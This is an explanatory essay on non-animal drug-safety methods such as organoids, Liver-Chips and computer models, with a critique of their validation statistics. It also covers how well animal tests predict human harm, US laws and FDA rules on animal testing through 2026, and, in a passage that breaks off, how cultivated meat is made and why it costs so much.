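An organoid is a small cluster of cells, grown from stem cells, that arranges itself into a simplified organ. Scientists add a drug and look for dead cells, lost functions or changes in shape. In *High-Throughput Morphological Profiling of Patient-Derived Human Liver Organoids for Hepatotoxicity Hazard Identification*, Meyer, Garcia and colleagues (2026) grew liver organoids from six patients with liver injuries caused by drugs and from one healthy donor. They exposed the organoids to 54 compounds that damage the liver and 20 that do not, photographed them, and trained a machine-learning model to recognise the damage. The combined result was right for 51 of the 54 harmful compounds and 17 of the 20 harmless ones.

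A liver organoid test can help a company choose between compounds early on. However, Meyer and colleagues used about the same range of concentrations for every compound, so their result shows whether a drug can harm liver cells, but not whether a patient's dose would. Organoids also usually lack immune cells and a blood supply.

An organ-on-a-chip keeps cells in flowing fluid. In the Liver-Chip, made by the Boston company Emulate, two fine channels run side by side through a block of clear silicone, separated by a porous membrane. The upper channel holds human liver cells in layers of gel. The lower one holds the cells that line the liver's blood vessels and two kinds of supporting cell, one of them an immune cell. A pump moves nutrient fluid through both channels at 30 microlitres an hour. Liver cells in an ordinary flat dish soon switch off many of the genes that make them useful for drug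 testing, but liver cells in the chip keep working for a week or more.

Scientists add the drug to the fluid for seven days and measure albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells make, and ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells. Doctors also measure ALT in patients to detect liver damage. The scientists then score how the cells look under a microscope. The test is intended for deciding which of three to five related compounds to develop further. The chip cannot show damage that depends on another organ or on immune cells arriving from elsewhere in the body, and its silicone soaks up some drugs.

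Tests on heart cells are further along in practice. *Translating NAM Innovation into Regulatory Practice* (2026), a set of slides by the FDA scientist Blinova, describes human heart muscle cells, made from stem cells, that beat on a plate of electrodes, which record how long the cells take to reset. In a 2018 study, the test separated drugs with a high or intermediate risk of torsades from low-risk drugs with an accuracy of 0.87, and companies have since sent the FDA more than a hundred reports that use such cells. *iPSC-derived RPE as a context-of-use defined NAM framework* (2026) counts these tests among the best-established of their type, but treats them as one part of the evidence, not a general replacement for the usual studies.

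### Computer models

Some computer programs calculate how much of a drug will reach each organ. They treat the body as a set of compartments, such as blood, liver and fat, joined by known blood flows, and calculate the concentration in each over time. This step is needed to tell whether the concentration that killed cells in a dish would occur in a patient. *Integration of in vitro and in silico approaches* (Geci, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with cell tests to predict liver injury.

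Other programs learn from drugs with known effects. In 2026 the FDA agreed to consider an AI "digital liver" that compares the chemical structure of a new drug with those of older ones. The agency expects it to complement other evidence before the first human trial. But structure alone can be misleading. The antibiotic trovafloxacin is notorious for causing liver damage, while its close chemical relative levofloxacin very rarely causes it.

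The shortage of drugs whose effects in people are well documented also limits these models. *Development of an AI model for DILI-level prediction* (2025) used 30 compounds to build a model that grades liver risk from images of organoids. *Integrating multi-type features and knowledge graph for graded prediction* (2026) describes a model that correctly classified every harmless drug in an independent check, but the check included only four.

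### What the Liver-Chip figures mean

Validation means showing that a test gives reliable and relevant answers for a stated purpose. Reliability requires that different laboratories get the same result. To check relevance, scientists run the test on drugs whose effect on people they already know, and calculate four figures:

- sensitivity = harmful drugs the test flags ÷ all harmful drugs
- specificity = harmless drugs the test clears ÷ all harmless drugs
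- positive predictive value = harmful drugs the test flags ÷ all drugs it flags
- negative predictive value = harmless drugs the test clears ÷ all drugs it clears

In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (2022), Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, most of whom worked for Emulate, reported that the chip had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100% across 27 drugs. They used 870 chips, and the staff who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know which drug was which. An industry consortium had proposed most of the drugs, including seven pairs of chemically related drugs in which one was clearly more toxic than the other.

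For each drug, the team divided the lowest concentration that harmed the cells by the highest concentration in patients' blood. A low ratio meant the drug was toxic near its normal dose. With a cut-off of 50, taken from earlier work on liver spheroids (balls of liver cells), the chip identified 12 of 15 harmful drugs. The published figures come from a second analysis, in which the team corrected for the part of each drug that sticks to blood proteins and chose a new cut-off, 375, to get the highest sensitivity without any false alarms.

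| Liver cells from | Harmful drugs flagged | Sensitivity | Harmless drugs cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor 1 | 17 of 22 | 77% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Donor 2 | 11 of 15 | 73% | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Both donors | 13 of 15 | 87% | 3 of 3 | 100% |

So the headline figures come from 18 drugs, not 27, and only three of the 18 were harmless. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless drugs would still get all three right about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Ewart and colleagues give a margin of error for the sensitivity, 61.5% to 96.0%, but none for the specificity. By the standard calculation, three out of three is compatible with a true specificity as low as 29%. They also chose the cut-off to avoid false alarms among these same drugs, so the lack of false alarms is unsurprising, and the cut-off can only be tested on new drugs.

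The results also depend on which drugs are labeled harmful. Levofloxacin and the diabetes drug pioglitazone were the safer drugs in their pairs, but the sensitivity figures count them as harmful, following a published ranking of liver risk. The chip flagged pioglitazone but not levofloxacin. If both count as harmless, sensitivity rises to 12 of 13 and specificity falls to 4 of 5.

A drug company needs to know the predictive values, which also depend on how common harmful drugs are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs would injure the liver and the sensitivity really is 87%.

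| True specificity | Harmful drugs flagged | Harmless drugs flagged | Chance that a flagged drug is harmful | Chance that a cleared drug is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87 | 0 | 100% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 87 | 90 | 49% | 98.4% |
| 70% | 87 | 270 | 24% | 98.0% |

Ewart and colleagues write that a compound that gives a toxic signal in the chip has about an 87% probability of harming people. They confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. If the chip's specificity were 90%, about half of the compounds a company dropped because of it would be safe.

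The harmful drugs in the study were included because they had got through animal testing. Any drug that animal tests had correctly stopped would never have reached patients, so it could not have been included. This explains why Ewart, Emulate's chief scientist, wrote in the trade magazine GEN that animals had a sensitivity of 0% for these drugs, which had together killed more than 200 patients. The study is useful because it shows that a human chip can catch some of the harmful drugs that animal tests miss, but it does not show how many of the drugs that animal tests catch the chip would miss.

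Jonny Sexton of the University of Michigan, later one of Meyer's co-authors, told GEN that the chosen drugs mostly harm liver cells directly and do more damage at higher doses. He pointed out that the set left out less predictable injuries that involve the immune system, such as those from the antibiotic Augmentin. These injuries are a large part of the problem because they affect only a few patients and have no clear relation to dose.

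### Later and larger tests

Tests on larger sets of drugs have produced some false alarms. A test of 152 approved drugs on liver microtissues made by the Swiss company InSphero had a sensitivity of 71.7% and a specificity of 88.9%, according to Technology Networks' *Prediction of Liver Toxicity Revolutionized in Largest 3D In Vitro Benchmarking Study*. The company's summary in Swiss Biotech's *InSphero & FDA* says the microtissues flagged 80% of the drugs that makers had withdrawn for liver harm. Meyer and colleagues' organoids had a specificity of 85%, with a margin of error from 62% to 97%. If one candidate in ten is harmful, about 42% of the compounds that the microtissues flag would be harmful, and about 41% of those that the organoids flag.

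Perfect scores still appear in small tests. For example, *In Vitro Three-Dimensional Human Liver Model* (2026) reports 100% specificity from a test of about ten drugs.

Repeat results for the Liver-Chip itself come mainly from Emulate, which sent the FDA its full case for official acceptance in September 2026. Medical Design & Development's *Emulate Advances Human Liver-Chip as Drug Development Tool* (2026) reports the company's claim of consistent results across three independent laboratories and three cell donors. The proposed use is narrow, with companies comparing a drug candidate's liver risk to that of another drug in the same class (FDA, 2024).

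*Comparative Analysis of Species-Specific Hepatocyte Function and Drug Effects* (Negi, Sakolish and colleagues, 2025) describes a more independent test of a rival liver chip, done at Texas A&M University with co-authors from several drug companies. The researchers filled the chip with liver cells from humans, monkeys, rats and dogs and tested three drugs. One was fialuridine, which had looked safe for the liver in animals but killed five people in a trial in the 1990s. The chips reproduced the known differences between species. But the human cells covered 82% of the channels on day 4 and only 57% on day 14, and the equipment could run just 72 conditions at once. *Road map for primary hepatocyte qualification in human liver organ models* (2026) adds that there is no common standard for choosing the cells, which makes it hard for one laboratory to reproduce another's results.

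### How well animal tests predict human harm

The usual starting point for judging how well animal tests predict harm in people is a 2000 survey by Harry Olson and colleagues. Twelve drug companies reported on 150 compounds that had caused 221 kinds of harm in people. According to *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, at least one animal species had shown 71% of those harms. Non-rodents, such as dogs and monkeys, had shown 63% on their own, and rodents 43%. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* (2009) objects to using this survey as proof that animal tests predict well. The survey began with harms in people, so it measures sensitivity but not how often animal tests raise false alarms.

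False alarms can be very common. The 2019 review also covers an analysis of 287 drug ingredients that companies had tested for cancer in rodents. The tests were positive for 161, with a sensitivity of 73% but a positive predictive value of only 20%. These figures imply that about 130 of the 161 positives were false alarms and that the specificity was a little under 50%. Regulators would lose many useful drugs if they treated every positive rodent test as final, but in practice they also weigh the dose and the likely mechanism.

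The largest recent study is by two Johnson & Johnson scientists. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) compared records for 7,565 drugs. It used likelihood ratios, which measure how far a result in animals should change the odds of the same harm in people. A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative, and a ratio above 10 is strong. For conventional drugs, a fall in infection-fighting white blood cells had a ratio of 16.1. If 20% of drugs cause that harm in people, seeing it in animals raises the chance to about 80%. The broad label "hepatotoxicity" had a ratio of 2.2, which would raise a 20% chance to only about 35%.

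The absence of harm in animals was much less informative, and for most groups of organs it barely changed the odds of harm in people. A smaller industry study of 182 drugs found a negative predictive value of 86%, which seems to conflict with this result but would be only a small improvement if 80% of drugs were free of a given harm anyway. Liu and Fan's figures are also rough, because companies do not look for every harm in every study and the number of true negatives is an estimate.

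Critics regard this weakness as decisive. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* (2019) argues that a clean result in animals lets a drug proceed to human trials, so a test that cannot predict safety fails at its main purpose. Toxicologists can reply that they also use animals to choose a low starting dose and to decide which organs doctors should watch, which a yes-or-no score ignores. This reply is weaker for harms that animals do not show at any dose. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* (2020) found that animal studies of 108 cancer drugs were poor at capturing harms to the nerves, mind, skin, lungs and heart.

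Over 90% of drugs that pass animal tests fail in human trials, a figure often cited by people who want to replace those tests. It does not measure the tests' accuracy, because it leaves out every drug that they stopped, rightly or wrongly, and combines failures with different causes. Richard Harrison's count of later-stage failures in 2013–2015 attributed about half to drugs that did not work and about a quarter to safety, and companies dropped others for commercial reasons. When a drug does not work, the cause may well be a poor animal model of the disease, but toxicity studies are not designed to test whether a drug works.

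If Harrison's proportions held throughout, about 90 of every 100 drugs entering trials would fail, about 22 of them over safety. Ewart and colleagues attribute 13% of safety failures to liver injury, or about three of those 22 drugs, so even a perfect liver test would leave the failure rate close to 90%.

### Which animal tests can go

| Question | Usual animals | Non-animal method | Can it replace the animals? |
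|---|---|---|---|
| Skin and eye irritation | Rabbits | Reconstructed skin and cornea | Yes, for most substances |
| Fever-causing contamination | Rabbits | Human white blood cells | Yes, after checks on each product |
| Safety of antibody drugs | Monkeys | Human cells, protein panels, data from similar drugs | Sometimes, for well-known targets |
| Heart rhythm | Dogs, monkeys | Human heart cells | In part |
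| Liver injury | Rats, dogs, monkeys | Spheroids, organoids, chips, computer models | Not yet, but they add warnings |
| Cancer | Rats, mice | Case built from existing evidence | Sometimes, for the rat study |
| Fertility and foetal development | Rats, rabbits | Embryo-cell tests, placenta chips | Rarely |
| Long-term harm to the whole body | Rats, dogs, monkeys | None | No |
| Behaviour and mood | Mainly rats and mice | None | No |

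The animal tests that scientists can replace concern a single event in a known type of cell. Long-term animal studies are harder to replace because they can also reveal harms that nobody expected, possibly in an organ that nobody thought to put on a chip. *A new in vitro rat liver platform capturing biological diversity* (Wangikar, Cherradi and colleagues, 2026) states that no validated alternative can assess whole-body toxicity on its own. Pregnancy is also hard to model because it involves two bodies and a placenta that change from week to week. One proposal on Blinova's list, a chip of the tissue where the placenta meets the womb, would only help interpret a worrying result already found in rodents.

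Replacing animals is even harder in basic research, which uses far more of them than safety testing does, because scientists often don't know in advance what they are looking for. Emma Robinson, who studies emotion in rats at the University of Bristol, told Christensen that this kind of research is hard to do in an organoid.

Scientists who expect fast replacement argue that a new method need only support a particular decision better than a rat test does, not reproduce a whole body, and that rats have a poor record. An FDA official told reporters in March 2026 that data from the new methods can be "much more predictive", and the agency's 2025 roadmap set a goal of making animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. Supporters also complain that regulators hold chips to a standard of proof that nobody ever applied to animal tests.

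Skeptics reply that a set of good single-organ tests is not equivalent to a safety study. Chris Magee of the British group Understanding Animal Research told Christensen that comparing the methods was like comparing "a butter knife to a screwdriver". *Human organoids and organ-on-chip systems for AI-guided therapeutic discovery* (2026) predicts that regulators will accept the new methods one defined use at a time. Some people on both sides have a financial interest. Emulate sells chips, while Charles River, which calls liver chips expensive and complicated to maintain, earns much of its income from laboratory animals and animal studies.

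For the tests in the lower half of the table, the doubters have the better evidence. For liver injury, the dispute is partly about whether chips replace animal studies, because a chip can be useful without replacing any required study. Ewart and colleagues propose using their chip before the animal studies, so that companies drop bad compounds sooner and use fewer animals on them. But they also expect better prediction to attract more investment in drugs, and their economic model keeps the number of projects entering human trials the same. Each of those projects would still go through animal testing first, so the chip would reduce animal use only for the compounds that companies dropped earlier.

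## What have US laws and agencies changed about animal testing?

Companies that test a drug on a liver chip still go on to test it in animals, and until recently one reason was the wording of US law. Congress changed that wording in December 2022, so a company may now ask to start a human trial without animal data. Congress did not ban any animal test or require the FDA to accept any particular substitute. The plans, guidance and rule that federal agencies have issued since then also leave the choice to companies and FDA reviewers.

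### The law before 2022

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 did not mention animals in its section on new drugs, though campaigners often claim that federal law had required animal tests since that year, as in Species Unite's *Despite Modernization Act FDA Still Requiring Animal Testing*. Congress passed the Act after a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than a hundred people. The maker had dissolved the drug in a poison, diethylene glycol, without checking whether the mixture was safe. Under the Act, the government had to refuse a new drug unless the maker had done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it was safe. Animal testing was the obvious method at the time, but the wording allowed others.

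Congress first mentioned animals in the section in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. It expanded subsection 505(i), which covers drugs that companies want to try in people, to let the government make such trials conditional on reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)". Congress did not itself require animal tests, because the text said that regulations "may" impose these conditions, within the "discretion" of the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA.

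The FDA did demand animal tests. Its regulations asked for studies "involving laboratory animals or in vitro" (in glassware), and international guidelines recommended long studies in a rodent and a non-rodent species. The agency has 30 days to block a proposed trial, and few companies would risk that by leaving a species out. Vanda Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, took the risk when it sought to give patients tradipitant for longer than twelve weeks without first giving it to dogs for nine months. The FDA refused, Vanda sued in 2019, and a federal court sided with the agency in 2020.

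### The FDA Modernization Act 2.0

Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 as section 3209 of a large spending law, which President Biden signed on 29 December 2022. The act replaced a few words in three places in existing law.

| Subject | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before a human trial | "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" | "nonclinical tests" |
| Data tables sent with the application | "animal or human studies" | "nonclinical tests or human studies" |
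| Near-copies of biological drugs (biosimilars) | "animal studies (including the assessment of toxicity)" | "an assessment of toxicity", which may rely on other studies |

The third change was the most concrete, because the old law had required biosimilar applications to include animal studies unless the FDA waived them.

Congress also defined a nonclinical test as either a test "in vitro, in silico, or in chemico" (in cells or glassware, on a computer, or with chemicals alone) or a "nonhuman in vivo test" (in a living animal). The definition gives five examples: cell-based assays, organ chips, computer models, other biology-based methods such as bioprinting, and animal tests. A company can therefore still comply by submitting only rat and dog studies, as it could under the old law.

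In the model of a buyer's choice, a legal preference for the animal version appears as a negative r. The 2022 Act moved r closer to zero but, unlike a tax or a ban, added no cost to the animal version.

The Act did not order the FDA to rewrite its regulations, and the agency did not change them for almost four years. The Center for a Humane Economy (2023), a campaign group that had pushed for the Act, complained in a letter that the regulations no longer matched the law, and correctly pointed out that a statute prevails over a conflicting regulation. But the FDA's application reviewers worked from the regulations, so a company could be delayed by a year even if it won an argument about the statute.

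### The roadmap and the antibody guidance

The FDA's April 2025 roadmap, which has no legal force, aims to make animal safety studies the exception sometime between 2028 and 2030. The agency started with antibody drugs and planned to move on to other biological drugs and then to conventional ones.

A year later, the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) lists eight goals from the roadmap and marks six as achieved and two as exceeded. Some of these grades are generous. The agency counts a public store of toxicity data as achieved but adds that it is still developing it. It also lists among its accomplishments the first AI tool it has qualified for use in drug development, but that tool reads liver biopsies from patients in clinical trials. This is work pathologists would otherwise do, so the tool does not replace animal tests. The report does not give the number of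 animals that companies used before or after the roadmap.

One of the goals marked as exceeded was to encourage companies to submit results from new methods alongside animal data. This stage may be necessary, since reviewers need to see both kinds of result for the same drug before they can trust the new methods. But a company that runs both tests still uses as many animals as before.

The antibody guidance is more likely to spare animals. In December 2025 the FDA issued a draft, *Monoclonal Antibodies: Streamlined Nonclinical Safety Studies*, under which companies can often omit the six-month study in monkeys. According to RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation, the draft gives examples of cases that may still need studies of three months or longer, and says companies proposing a shorter programme should set out their evidence. Some commenters wanted the FDA to extend the approach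 beyond single-target antibodies.

The FDA expects the change to save hundreds of monkeys a year. American laboratories reported using about 68,000 monkeys and other primates in 2019, so even 900 fewer would be a cut of just over 1%. The financial saving is also small. At the FDA's figure of up to $50,000 each, the 144 monkeys in a typical antibody programme cost at most about $7.2 million, or about 1% of the $650 million to $750 million that a company spends on developing the drug. One of the FDA's two sources for these figures is a cost calculator on the website of Emulate, which sells organ chips. Time may matter more to companies than the price of the animals, because skipping a six-month study often lets them start longer human trials sooner.

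### The March 2026 draft guidance

On 18 March 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on how to validate new approach methodologies (NAMs), the regulators' name for newer test methods meant to replace, reduce or refine animal tests. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) sets out its four considerations:

- context of use: which decision about the drug the method will inform
- human biological relevance: whether the method reproduces the human biology that matters for that decision
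- technical characterization: whether the results are reliable and repeatable
- fit for purpose: whether the method works well enough for its role

The FDA may consider results from a method that has not been formally validated if the method suits the question and the results are part of a larger body of evidence.

Vanda, the company that had fought over the dog study, criticised the draft. According to Fierce Biotech, it objected that the FDA had given no clear example of an accepted method that fully replaces an animal test, cited little science, left unclear who wrote the document, and set "vague validation requirements". Vanda has an interest in looser demands, but any company could make its first complaint, since a list of accepted replacements would show companies which studies they can safely drop.

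The FDA did mention at least one replacement, a way to judge whether a drug will sensitise human skin without a test on the lymph nodes of mice (PharmTech, 2026). Skin sensitisation is a local reaction of a known type, the kind of harm that cells in a dish already predict best. The lack of other examples was partly deliberate, because the guidance sets out general principles and does not deal with specific methods (Federal Register, 2026).

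Other uses that the FDA suggests would not replace an animal study. RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* gives the example of a cell test that helps explain a harm seen in people but not reproducible in animals. Such a test would make drugs safer, but there was no useful animal test for it to replace.

In its progress report, the FDA overstated the draft's effect by claiming that it shifted the burden of proof and made human-relevant methods "the default". Companies still have to show that a new method is relevant and reliable, but they can submit a standard rat study without showing that rats predict the harm in question. A company that is unsure can ask the FDA for a meeting about its own drug. An FDA official told Christensen that companies had "historically" defaulted to animal research. They have little reason to stop if they must negotiate each exception in advance.

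The FDA announced at the same time that it had revised its advice on endotoxin tests to help manufacturers switch to recombinant reagents. This matters for horseshoe crabs because the recombinant test already works and paperwork was the remaining obstacle.

### NIH, CDC and EPA

The FDA decides what companies must show, but it pays for little animal research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, pays for a great deal of it. In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would stop developing new funding calls devoted exclusively to animal models, though scientists can still propose animal experiments under its other calls. The NIH has also put $87 million into organoid development and set up an office for non-animal methods. In March 2026 it announced awards of more than $150 million, including funding for seven centres to develop these methods.

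Delcianna Winders, who directs the Animal Law and Policy Institute at Vermont Law and Graduate School, told Christensen that $150 million was less than 1% of what the NIH spends each year on animal testing. If so, the NIH spends more than $15 billion a year on it, roughly a third of its budget. She added that the agency still funds seven primate research centres at universities. The NIH did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

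The Trump administration has reportedly told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which does its own research on infectious diseases, to phase out all its work on monkeys. The agency did not confirm this to CNN, but said it regularly reviews its primate studies and uses other methods "whenever feasible".

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides and industrial chemicals, set deadlines before the other agencies did. In 2019 its head, Andrew Wheeler, promised to cut the agency's requests and funding for mammal studies by 30% by 2025 and to end both by 2035, with only case-by-case exceptions. The agency dropped these deadlines under President Biden and has returned to the 2035 goal under President Trump. Since 2016 the law on industrial chemicals has also required the EPA to reduce and replace tests on vertebrates as far as practicable, a duty the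 FDA does not have under drug law.

### The 2026 rule and the FDA Modernization Act 3.0

On 21 September 2026 the FDA announced new wording for its regulations that replaces "animal tests" and "animal studies" with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies", using the definition that Congress adopted in 2022 (FDA, 2026). The agency stated that the rule does not prohibit animal studies, change the standard of evidence or impose new requirements. It also published 25 past cases in which it had considered the newer methods. According to National Law Review, the agency cautioned that listing a method does not mean it is generally approved.

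The FDA used a direct final rule. An agency normally proposes a rule, collects comments and then issues a final version. With a direct final rule, it issues the final version at once because it expects no serious objections. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the rule is due to take effect on 4 February 2027. If the FDA receives significant adverse comments, it will withdraw the rule and start again with an ordinary proposal, which it has already published alongside the rule.

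The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would require the same change, giving the health secretary one year to replace references to "animal" tests, data, studies, models and research. The bill lists 21 passages in the regulations to change, along with any others that need to match. The new wording would take effect as soon as the FDA published it, without a public comment period first.

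The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in the previous Congress, which ended before the House acted. The Senate passed a new version by unanimous consent in December 2025, and the House passed a nearly identical text on 20 July 2026. Because the texts differ, the Senate has to vote again. News reports up to 3 December 2026 mention neither a Senate vote on the House text nor a withdrawal of the FDA's rule. Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026) counted three weeks of work left after Thanksgiving, and any bill not passed by early January lapses.

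If the FDA's rule takes effect, the Act would add little except permanence. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) argues for passing it anyway, because a later administration could reverse the rule more easily than a statute. The recent turnover at the FDA supports this argument. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the rule, then resigned with effect from 4 December, three days before the comment period closes. His replacement, Sara Brenner, was also acting head in early 2025, when Species Unite petitioned her to enforce the 2022 Act.

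Rise for Animals also accepts that the rule may not change what laboratories do, and notes that the FDA does not expect it to change how drug developers behave.

### Why Congress changed the law

Most supporters of these bills made several arguments at once, saying that the new methods were more accurate, faster, cheaper or kinder. In Ripon Advance's *Carter, Buchanan unveil bipartisan FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2025), the bill's Republican sponsor, Buddy Carter, calls it "inhumane to rely solely on animal testing" when harmless methods predict human outcomes better. Carter objects to harming animals for a worse result but doesn't claim that animal tests are wrong in themselves, so his argument would allow a test with no good substitute to continue.

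Carter also promised to cut "unnecessary red tape", which appeals to members of Congress who have no particular interest in animals. His Democratic co-sponsor, Nanette Barragán, told Fierce Biotech that the change would help get treatments to patients faster. The FDA also gives scientific, economic and ethical reasons in its progress report, listing the scientific ones first.

The accuracy argument is only partly sound. Tests on human cells detect some immune reactions better than tests on monkeys do, but nothing can yet replace a long study of the whole body. The cost argument is weak for antibodies, for the reason already given. Neither weakness mattered much in Congress, because members left the FDA to decide, drug by drug, whether the new methods were good enough.

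The campaign came from people with strong moral convictions. Wayne Pacelle, president of the Center for a Humane Economy, has worked for animal protection for decades, and his group and others lobbied for both Acts. He told Fierce Biotech that the new methods were "scientifically superior" and the old tests "counterproductive". Like Friedrich with meat, he did not ask his audience to sacrifice anything for animals.

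A scandal at a Virginia site that bred beagles for laboratories may have helped the first Act pass in 2022. Federal investigators found poor veterinary care and too few staff there, and more than 4,000 beagles then left the site that year. Two subsidiaries of the breeder, Envigo, later pleaded guilty to breaking animal-welfare and clean-water laws. The scandal was about how a company kept its dogs, not whether tests on rats and dogs predict harm to humans, so any effect it had on Congress was moral.

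Public opinion had been moving in the same direction for years. According to Gallup figures that Christensen cites, 65% of Americans considered testing on animals morally acceptable in 2001. By September 2025, 47% did, and another 47% called it morally wrong. That is a large fall for a question about medicine, from which most people expect to benefit. But the poll did not measure whether people would accept a riskier drug or a longer wait for a cure to spare the animals. It also cannot show whether moral views changed first, since some people may have turned against animal testing because they heard that substitutes had made it unnecessary.

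The Senate passed the bill unanimously, under a procedure that one senator's objection would have blocked, which also shows how little the bill required of anyone. Animal breeders lost no legal right, and drug companies kept the right to use animals and gained another option. The industry values this freedom to choose. RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* describes drug and laboratory-animal groups asking the FDA to let them decide when to rely on animals in testing cancer drugs.

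The American drug laws don't fit the moral account, because they protect no animals, or the obsolescence account, because companies still needed animals for most tests when the laws passed. Campaigners acted out of moral conviction, but the promise of better and faster drugs won the votes. Congress has not passed a bill banning dog studies before a substitute existed. Such a bill would have shown how much the moral argument could achieve alone.

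### Are laboratories using fewer animals?

US figures cannot show whether animal use has fallen since 2022, because laboratories must report to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) only the species that the Animal Welfare Act covers, such as dogs, monkeys, rabbits and guinea pigs. The Act excludes fish and any mice, rats or birds bred for research.

Christensen reports that laboratories used more than 3.18 million of the covered animals in the past four years. That is about 795,000 a year, nearly the same as the 797,546 that the USDA counted in 2019. Use may have risen and then fallen within those years, but the average gives no sign of a large drop. The USDA also does not count drug safety tests separately from other research, so even a clear drop would not show that the new drug laws had caused it.

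The number of uncounted animals is much less certain. Winders told Christensen that including them would add at least 111 million. Christensen does not specify the period, but the figure matches the veterinarian Larry Carbone's published estimate of about 111 million mice and rats a year. Species Unite puts the yearly total for all animals at around 25 million. When estimates differ by more than a factor of four, a fall of even 30% would go unnoticed.

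Some investors expect demand for monkeys to last. newmoney's *30.000 πίθηκοι σε εγκαταστάσεις πειραμάτων*, a Greek report based on a Forbes article, describes plans by Safer Human Medicine, a company founded by a former chief executive of Envigo, to keep up to 30,000 long-tailed macaques at a site in Bainbridge. The company has raised $28 million, including $20 million in 2023, before the FDA's roadmap. But the plan was still active in October 2026, and one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, told Forbes that the country needs a reliable domestic supply of monkeys for research.

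Great Britain counts every procedure on a living vertebrate and records its purpose. The official totals were 4.14 million in 2015, 3.06 million in 2021, 2.76 million in 2022, 2.68 million in 2023 and 2.64 million in 2024. About 95% of these procedures involve mice, rats, birds and fish, which a count under American rules would leave out. The British total fell by about 5% a year before 2022 and about 2% a year afterward. That does not suggest that the American law had much effect abroad, although it could have had some, since companies usually test a drug once for all the countries where they hope to sell it. For the same reason, a company may keep running an animal test that the FDA no longer wants if regulators elsewhere still ask for it.

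Britain and the European Union have gone further than the United States in setting goals and legal duties. In November 2025 the British government published a strategy whose targets include ending skin and eye irritation tests on animals by the end of 2026 and cutting studies of how drugs move through the bodies of dogs and monkeys by at least 35% by 2030. The European Commission promised a roadmap in 2023 for ending animal tests of chemical safety, after more than a million people had signed a petition. EU law already forbids an animal experiment if EU legislation recognises another method that gives the result without a living animal, whereas a company in the United States may still choose the animal test.

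## How is cultivated meat made, and why does it still cost so much?

European scientists must use a recognised non-animal test where one exists, but no law makes anyone buy a substitute for meat. Cultivated meat therefore has to compete on taste and price. It still costs more than the chicken it would replace, mainly because animal cells grow badly outside an animal. A chicken's lungs remove carbon dioxide, its kidneys remove nitrogen waste and its immune system kills bacteria. A company that grows chicken cells in a tank has to do all this with pumps, filters and clean rooms.

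### From an animal to a cell bank

The process starts with a small tissue sample, which can be taken without harming the animal, according to the FDA's *Human Food Made with Cultured Animal Cells* (2025). Grist's *Why the future of meat production is in vats, not farms* describes a pig called Dawn, who lives at a sanctuary in upstate New York and from whom the company Mission Barns took a little fat. Technicians select the cells that grow best, freeze them in a bank, and start each later batch from it.

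The choice of cell affects every later step. Stem cells from embryos can divide without limit and turn into any tissue, but they need precise chemical signals to do so. Stem cells from adult muscle readily turn into muscle but stop dividing after a few dozen generations, so the company then needs another sample. Many companies prefer cells that have become immortal, by chance or through genetic engineering, because one sample can last indefinitely.

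Claire Robinson of the campaign group GMWatch calls these cells "cancer-type" in *Is Lab-Grown Meat Dead?*, an article in The Defender that is hostile to the technology. Cancer cells do divide without limit, but that alone does not make a cell cancerous, and the cultivated cells are dead by the time anyone eats them. The FDA accepted the safety case for Upside Foods' chicken in 2022.

Most animal cells grow only when attached to a surface, so to fill a large tank, a company has to adapt them to grow while floating freely in liquid. This is called suspension culture. The cells then divide about once a day. A tank of 20,000 litres, about the largest that drug makers use for animal cells, might hold 1.8 tonnes of them. A single cell weighs about three billionths of a gram and would have to double 49 times to reach that weight, which would take about seven weeks. Starting with ten million cells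 from the bank shortens this to about 26 days.

### How many cells a tank can hold

Cells produce lactate and ammonia as they feed, and both slow their growth. Humbird (2021), in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, simulated ordinary mammalian cells in a 20,000-litre tank and found that ammonia would stop their growth at only 7 grams of cells per litre. His cost estimates therefore assume cells with a much more efficient metabolism, which scientists would first have to develop. In the simulation, those cells reached 110 grams per litre.

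Carbon dioxide limits the size of the tank. Workers bubble gas through the liquid to bring in oxygen and carry off carbon dioxide. They can't bubble it too fast, because bubbles and stirring tear animal cells, which lack the tough wall that protects yeast and bacteria. A larger tank is deeper, so at the fastest safe speed each litre gets less gas and carbon dioxide builds up more easily. Humbird found that the cells have to be spread more thinly in tanks above 20,000 litres. Building bigger still saved money overall up to about 50,000 litres, but not beyond.

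These figures are for a fed-batch process, in which workers fill a tank, add nutrients while the cells multiply, and then empty it. In perfusion, a pump removes used liquid through a filter that keeps the cells in the tank, and fresh liquid replaces it. Humbird estimated that perfusion could support 195 grams of cells per litre. But even a pair of the largest filters could serve only a 2,000-litre tank, so a factory would need many small tanks.

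### What the cells eat

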